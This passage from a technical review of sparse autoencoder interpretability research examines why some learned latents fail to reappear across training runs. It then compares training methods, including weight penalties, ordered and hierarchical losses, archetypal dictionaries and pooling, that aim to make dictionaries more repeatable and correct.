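at every angle from 0° to 90°. The paper's example is equivalent to $\theta = 45°$, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Turning the latent towards either feature doesn't help either. Two runs could therefore stop at different angles, depending on their starting weights. Only reviving latent 2 would lead to the correct solution, which has no error.

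A low loss doesn't guarantee recovery either. With more latents than features, some solutions reconstruct every feature without a latent for any of them. The paper reports a synthetic test with four features in which the loss was close to zero but the learned directions matched none of the true ones. Plascencia's diffuse runs also ended with similar losses but dictionaries far from the true features. When runs have nearly equal losses but different latents, it is more likely that many solutions are of similar quality than that some runs got stuck in a poor one.

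### What unstable latents respond to

In the 96 GPT-2 runs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. More of the stable latents also fired very strongly.

The researchers had a language model write an explanation of each latent from text on which it fired. Explanations of unstable latents often mentioned spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The table shows how often certain words appeared in the explanations, grouped by how often the latent reappeared in other runs:

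| Word in the explanation | Reappears in under 5% of runs | In 5–10% | In at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |

Even latents that reappeared in only 5–10% of runs looked quite different from those that almost never reappeared. In a separate test, GPT-5 received 100 labelled explanations, with no description of what the labels meant, and then classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

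These are only tendencies, since some stable latents also respond to spelling. Rarity alone is a weak explanation, because a latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens still fires 1.8 million times in a billion training tokens.

### What happens when researchers remove them

To measure how much the latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of them to zero after encoding. Because unstable latents fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one:

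1. They chose $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones at random.
2. They set those latents to zero and reconstructed the activations from the rest.
3. They measured the explained variance, then replaced GPT-2's own activations with the reconstructions and measured how well it predicted the next token.
4. They repeated this ten times for each $N$.

Removing $4N$ unstable latents slightly reduced the explained variance and modestly affected GPT-2's predictions. Removing $N$ stable ones harmed both much more. Unstable latents fire less often, but that doesn't explain the difference, because at the average firing rates the unstable groups had about 1.6 times as many total activations as the stable ones. The researchers also repeated the test after rescaling each reconstruction to its original length, because removing latents tends to shorten it.

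However, the test averages over all tokens, so a latent for a rare string may matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires and still barely change the average.

### The same region, divided differently

An unstable latent may have no exact match because other runs divide the same region of activation space along different directions. Suppose one run has three latents along the perpendicular axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has

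$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2).$$

These vectors are also perpendicular and span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one run and a latent in the other is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern by treating all unstable decoder vectors in a run as one matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* summarises how many directions they use:

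$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

The effective rank of a set of vectors is $r$ if they extend equally along $r$ directions and not at all along the rest. For equally large groups of latents, the effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. Unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region, but one that still has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions.

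The region was similar in every run. The main directions of one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as the other run's own main directions did, which is the highest possible value. A classifier that identified unstable latents from their decoder vectors also worked nearly as well on other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.7.

Part of this agreement could arise because GPT-2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Decoder vectors may tend to point in those directions even if they don't represent shared concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues mention such uneven variation as a possible source of the structure.

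### A synthetic version of the problem

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared low-dimensional region can cause instability. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with generic directions and 20 with directions in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. They trained TopK autoencoders on these inputs from several seeds.

Latents for the generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. Latents for the 20 planar features reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched less closely. Results were similar for other numbers of active features and for shared regions with more dimensions.

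Inputs with eight active features need a spark above 16 to guarantee recovery, but any three features in the plane reduce the spark to 3. An input contains 1.6 features from the plane on average. When two occur together, their sum also lies in the plane, so one latent in the direction of their sum can replace both and leave room for another feature.

Different choices of direction within the plane cannot fully explain a reappearance probability of 0.25, though. If a run had four latents evenly spaced around the plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.707, which is above the paper's usual threshold of 0.7, so all planar latents from other runs would count as matched. The low probability suggests that the learned latents also included directions outside the plane or covered the plane very unevenly.

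The researchers could still partly recover the true planar features from the reconstruction errors. For inputs where exactly one unstable latent fired, they added its contribution back to the error, which gave an estimate of the missing feature. They then clustered these estimates and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres. The new vectors matched the true features much better, but explained variance did not improve after they retrained the encoder. Training on squared error therefore did little to favour the true directions.

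This shows that features in a shared plane can produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

### Latents in crowded regions return more often

Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours were more likely to reappear. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that unstable latents might come from crowded regions with many interchangeable directions.

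They measured *neighbour crowding*, a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then tested how well this and five other statistics from a single run separated stable latents from unstable ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for Pythia-70M with $k = 64$ were:

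| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from all six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Error added by removing the latent, when it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average value when it fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

All six together reached 0.869. The test excluded latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, which probably made the task easier. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2 small, but it was less accurate there, at 0.698.

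On GPT-2 small, firing frequency predicted which latents reappear no better than guessing, even though Gerasimov and colleagues found a large difference in average frequency between stable and unstable latents on the same model. A few very active stable latents can raise the average without making frequency useful for ranking most latents by stability. Lim and colleagues also excluded the rarest latents, those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

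The researchers tested whether crowding predicts stability only because densely packed vectors are more likely to match something by chance. They used the random rotation described earlier, which preserves a dictionary's internal geometry but leaves no matches at the usual threshold. They then labelled the latents with the highest remaining similarities as stable, keeping the share of stable latents the same. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of about 0.501, no better than chance.

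But rotation also moves any region that the runs share. A latent in a crowded region might still match a neighbour of its true counterpart, since many directions there are close enough to match. The earlier firing patterns make this unlikely, because matched latents fired on mostly the same tokens and second-best matches did not. Matched latents also correlated more strongly in the most crowded tenth (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). The combined AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.872, when latents counted as stable only if their activations also correlated by at least 0.5.

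Lim and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with several latents, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights. Their checks are good evidence that stable latents really correspond across runs. They provide less evidence about the shared region described by Gerasimov and colleagues, because that account concerns latents without a match.

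The two findings are compatible because effective rank describes how many dimensions a whole group of latents uses, while crowding describes the distance between close neighbours. For example, a group of 450 mutually perpendicular vectors uses only 450 of 768 dimensions, yet none of them has a close neighbour.

Crowding doesn't prove that a latent is correct either, because latents that mix in the same correlated feature also crowd together. Lim and colleagues had no ground-truth features to compare with, so they could not test for this mixing.

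### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts may have no individual directions to recover. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a concept with several dimensions can have many equally valid sets of latents, so different runs can be expected to find different sets.

Two runs can learn different latents when different sets of latents fit the data equally well. Suppose a concept can take any position on a circle, with all positions equally common. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by the same angle gives another exact solution with the same average L1 penalty. If two runs differ by a rotation of 60 degrees, the closest latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match, although both runs reconstruct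 the circle exactly.

Unlike the synthetic test with 20 planar features, this example has no correct set of directions that training failed to find, so neither longer training nor a better encoder would make the runs agree. Instead, a researcher would need to compare the planes that the latents span.

The ambiguity depends on how the concept is distributed. If a concept has only seven values, such as the days of the week, and the dictionary has room for seven latents, each day can have its own latent, with only one active at a time. Pressure for sparsity would then favour that solution over a rotated one.

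### Whether unstable latents are dispensable

Many unstable latents have explanations that seem to work. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoder, about 1,020 unstable latents, probably well over half of the total, had explanations that predicted with more than 70% accuracy whether the latent fires in a passage. This test may be lenient because the researchers drew only two of each latent's 14 test passages at random, so an evaluator that always predicted firing could apparently pass. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

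Some directions that rarely reappear also seem to help reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and built a dictionary from those that reappeared most often. When they trained it further, some latents moved towards directions that were less likely to reappear. Training on the reconstruction loss would not be expected to move latents towards those directions if they were useless for reconstruction.

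However, unstable latents alone are a poor starting point for a dictionary. A dictionary initialized from the least reproducible latents in the pool explained less variance than one initialized from random weights, after each had trained for two million tokens. Stable latents were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a similar latent in GPT-2's next layer, which suggests that the model more often carries their directions forward.

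Leaving out unstable latents would therefore probably remove little from a broad account of what the model computes. It is riskier for someone who wants to detect a rare name or string, because the latent that activates on it may appear in only one run.

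## Training changes that make the selection more repeatable

Several groups have changed the training procedure so that repeated runs find more of the same latents. Such a change may rule out wrong dictionaries, but it may also make every run choose the same dictionary from many that fit equally well, whether or not it is the right one. In the extreme case, a method that ignored the activations and always returned the same list of directions would agree perfectly between runs. Researchers therefore can't rely on higher agreement alone to show that the latents are right, and also need to compare them with known features.

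### Penalising large weights

The simplest change adds a penalty on the autoencoder's weights:

$$\lambda_w \big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\big).$$

A penalty on weight size should steer training toward the dictionary with the smallest weights when several reconstruct the activations about equally well. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested this on TopK autoencoders whose decoder columns had unit length. The fixed length makes the decoder part of the penalty constant, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder rows.

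On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive at $k = 40$. The number of latents that passed therefore rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary. Training an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they left that for future work.

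The ordinary autoencoders were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a similar decoder vector in another run. Lim and colleagues found that 64% were stable at the same layer of Pythia-70M, using autoencoders with $k = 64$ and half as many latents. The penalty might help less when the baseline is better trained.

The penalty also made some latents harder to explain. Of 300 live latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder, 115 had no valid automatic explanation, whereas all 300 from the ordinary autoencoder had one. Among latents with an explanation, steering the model's text succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. Counting every attempt on the 115 unexplained latents as a failure would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

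### Putting the latents in a fixed order

A Matryoshka loss requires a few nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation, but latents within a group can still swap places. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give every latent its own level:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p_\ell\, \|x - \hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_\ell$ uses only those of the first $\ell$ latents that TopK has selected, and $p_\ell$ is the weight of that level. The first latent must be useful alone, the second must add to it, and so on.

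Fixing the order of the latents does not by itself raise the usual agreement scores, because these scores match latents regardless of position. To raise them, the loss must also change the directions that the latents learn. In a theorem, Wang and colleagues claim that if the dictionary meets the spark condition, the best solution is the true dictionary, with its features sorted from most to least frequent.

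The earlier hedging example contradicts this. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with feature 2 on 10%. With equal weight on the two levels, the true dictionary has a loss of 0.050, all from the first level. Turning the first decoder vector about 7 degrees towards feature 2, without changing the code, lowers the loss to 0.044. The full reconstruction gets slightly worse, but the first level improves by more. The proof assumes that the best ordered solution also has the lowest error at the last level, which is false here.

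On Gemma 2 2B, ordered autoencoders with 4,096 latents put them in a similar order in each run, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Their early latents agreed more between runs than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but their later latents agreed less, and average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. The ordered autoencoders also reconstructed slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar losses.

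Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of autoencoders on Pythia-70M, using two different text collections. When both autoencoders in a pair started from the same weights, their latents had an average similarity of 0.8 and were in nearly the same order. The researchers attribute this to later latents that barely moved from their starting weights, which means much of the agreement came from the shared start rather than the text.

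### Reconstructing with several limits at once

HierarchicalTopK, a method by Balagansky and colleagues, trains one dictionary to reconstruct each input under several limits $k$ on the number of active latents. It ranks latents by their values on each input, so their order can change between inputs. As in the earlier test with two limits, the smaller limits should rule out dictionaries that reconstruct well only with extra latents.

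Gerasimov and colleagues compared HierarchicalTopK with ordinary TopK on layer 7 of GPT-2, using 16,384 latents:

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

HierarchicalTopK explained less variance than TopK with the same number of active latents. Its explained variance fell between that of TopK with $k = 32$ and $k = 48$, but it had fewer unstable latents than either, so lowering $k$ in TopK would not achieve the same result.

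Some of the latents that the runs agree on could still be incorrect, because low limits can lead several runs to learn the same mixtures of correlated features. The two-limit loss avoided such mixtures only when the higher limit had much more weight. GPT-2's true features are not known, so they can't be used to check whether HierarchicalTopK balances its limits well.

Gerasimov and colleagues also changed how the loss measures error. With $e$ for the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the activations, they minimised

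$$e^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha} e .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error. Larger values give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, where unstable latents may get too weak a training signal. The reweighting reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance. Some drop was inevitable because explained variance is based on the ordinary squared error.

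### Tying decoder vectors to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where decoder vectors can point. They first group the activations of an image model into 32,000 clusters and record the centre of each. Every decoder vector must then be a weighted average of these centres, apart from a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

Here each row of $D$ is a decoder vector, and each row of $C$ is a cluster centre. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Training learns $W$ and the correction $\Lambda$, whose size is capped, but doesn't change $C$. Decoder vectors can no longer point in directions far from the data, so runs have less room to differ.

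On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same (89.3% and 89.5%), but the dictionary was more redundant. Its two most similar vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. One direction accounted for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK. That makes all the decoder vectors somewhat more alike, but not nearly enough to explain a similarity of 0.927.

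The starting weights may explain more. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so each decoder vector starts at one cluster centre. Runs that use the same list of centres therefore start with identical dictionaries, whatever their seed. Training TopK autoencoders from those centres without the restriction would show how much the restriction contributes.

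Fel and colleagues also compared decoder vectors with the directions that image classifiers use for their output classes. With about 32,000 latents on ConvNeXt, the average similarity between a class direction and its nearest decoder vector was 0.56 for the archetypal autoencoder with the largest correction and 0.17 for TopK. This is evidence that the archetypal autoencoder's latents are relevant to the model as well as repeatable. But class directions may resemble averages of the images in each class, which would favour a dictionary made from averages.

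The method may not transfer easily to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Controlling how often each latent fires

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Sheen and colleagues divide the latents into equal groups and give each group a target firing frequency. The first target might be 10% of inputs, and each later target is half the one before. They intend this to reserve some latents for common features and others for rare ones in every run.

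The optimiser trains all the weights except the encoder biases. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the biases:

1. If a latent fires more often than its target, its bias falls by a small fraction of its highest recent pre-activation.
2. If it fires on fewer than about one input in a million, its bias rises by a small fraction of the average highest pre-activation in its group.
3. Otherwise, its bias stays the same.

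All biases stay between −1 and 0. The lower bound allows a latent for an extremely common feature to fire more often than its target. A latent that fires less often than its target keeps its bias unless it is almost dead, so the target works more like an upper limit.

Chen and colleagues report that, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, their training method produces more consistent latents between runs than TopK does, with a comparable balance between sparsity and reconstruction. They report that L1 autoencoders are also consistent but have a worse balance.

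They also prove that bias adaptation recovers all the true features when the data follow their statistical model, in which each activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of features. This result covers the training process, while the spark-based results describe only the best solution. The proof depends on conditions that real activations may not meet. The researchers also choose the frequency targets, so two runs could agree partly because both follow the same schedule.

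### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built the pooled dictionary mentioned earlier without changing the loss:

1. They trained several ordinary TopK autoencoders with different seeds.
2. They went through all the latents in turn and added each one to a pool, unless its decoder vector had a similarity of at least 0.7 to one already there.
3. They estimated how often each pooled latent reappeared across the runs.
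4. They started a new autoencoder with the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it for about two million tokens.

The new autoencoder explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The other measures were mixed:

| Measure (higher is better) | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanation score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
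| Removing a misleading cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Removing one class without harming others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

A modest number of runs filled most of the dictionary with stable latents, but even that takes several times as much compute as training one autoencoder. Removing duplicates could also discard real features, because stable latents often have close neighbours and this method keeps only one of any two latents whose similarity reaches 0.7.

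The latents were highly stable at the start because the researchers selected them for stability. In one run, all the selected latents had a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but some drifted below that after the brief training. The ordinary loss therefore does not preserve the selected dictionary, though two million tokens of training is too little to show how far the drift would go.

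### Training autoencoders to agree

An earlier method made agreement part of the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several TopK autoencoders in parallel and added the penalty

$$\alpha\,(1 - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in another autoencoder, averaged over all pairs of autoencoders. They also restarted an autoencoder with new random weights if too many latents were inactive early in training.

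They reasoned that a latent found in several runs is more likely to be a true feature. They checked this on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, using two ordinary autoencoders. A latent's similarity to its match in the other run correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature, so agreement between runs was informative but far from conclusive.

About 15 latents per autoencoder were very similar between the runs but did not resemble any true feature. They rarely fired. Some starting weights led to only about five such latents, and choosing those weights raised the correlation to 0.668. Also adding the agreement penalty eliminated these latents, and the autoencoders recovered more of the true features.

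On GPT-2 small, Marks and colleagues trained five autoencoders together, each with a different $k$. Adding the penalty lowered the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at $k = 6$, but raised it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at $k = 30$. The autoencoders were poor with or without the penalty, since replacing the first feedforward layer's output with their reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.12 to between 9 and 11. The autoencoders were trained on only two million tokens, so these results are weak evidence about well-trained ones.

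When the training loss directly rewards agreement between autoencoders, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that their latents are correct. Using agreement as a check would require comparing autoencoders from separate training groups.

### Comparing agreement with correctness

Wang and colleagues measured both on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions. Five features were active on each input, and some were much more common than others. They trained ten runs per method and averaged the similarity of matched decoder vectors:

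| Method | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

For the first three methods, runs were more similar to each other than to the true dictionary, so they must have shared some of their errors. Ranking the methods by agreement also put two of them in the wrong order, because TopK runs agreed with each other more than Matryoshka runs with fixed sizes did, but were further from the true features.

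The ordered autoencoders did best on both measures, despite the flaw in the theorem. The test suited them because the features had a clear order of frequency. Their reconstruction error was also less than a third of TopK's. This surprised the researchers and may mean the other methods were poorly trained. In a second test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, the ordered, TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders all had a similarity of about 0.9 to the true features when those were almost equally common.

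Low agreement between runs does not prove that the latents are wrong either. Runs with spare latents can differ even when each has found the true features, as happened in a synthetic test by Song and colleagues.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar check on images. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and passed them through image models. They then trained dictionaries with one latent per object and measured how accurately each object's best latent showed whether the object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was about 0.94 for the archetypal autoencoder, the more repeatable method, and 0.81 for TopK.

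Convex NMF, an older method that also builds its dictionary from data points, had the highest agreement between runs (0.933) of all the methods tested on DINOv2, but its accuracy on the collages was only 76%, slightly below simple clustering. For comparison, always answering that an object is absent would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20.
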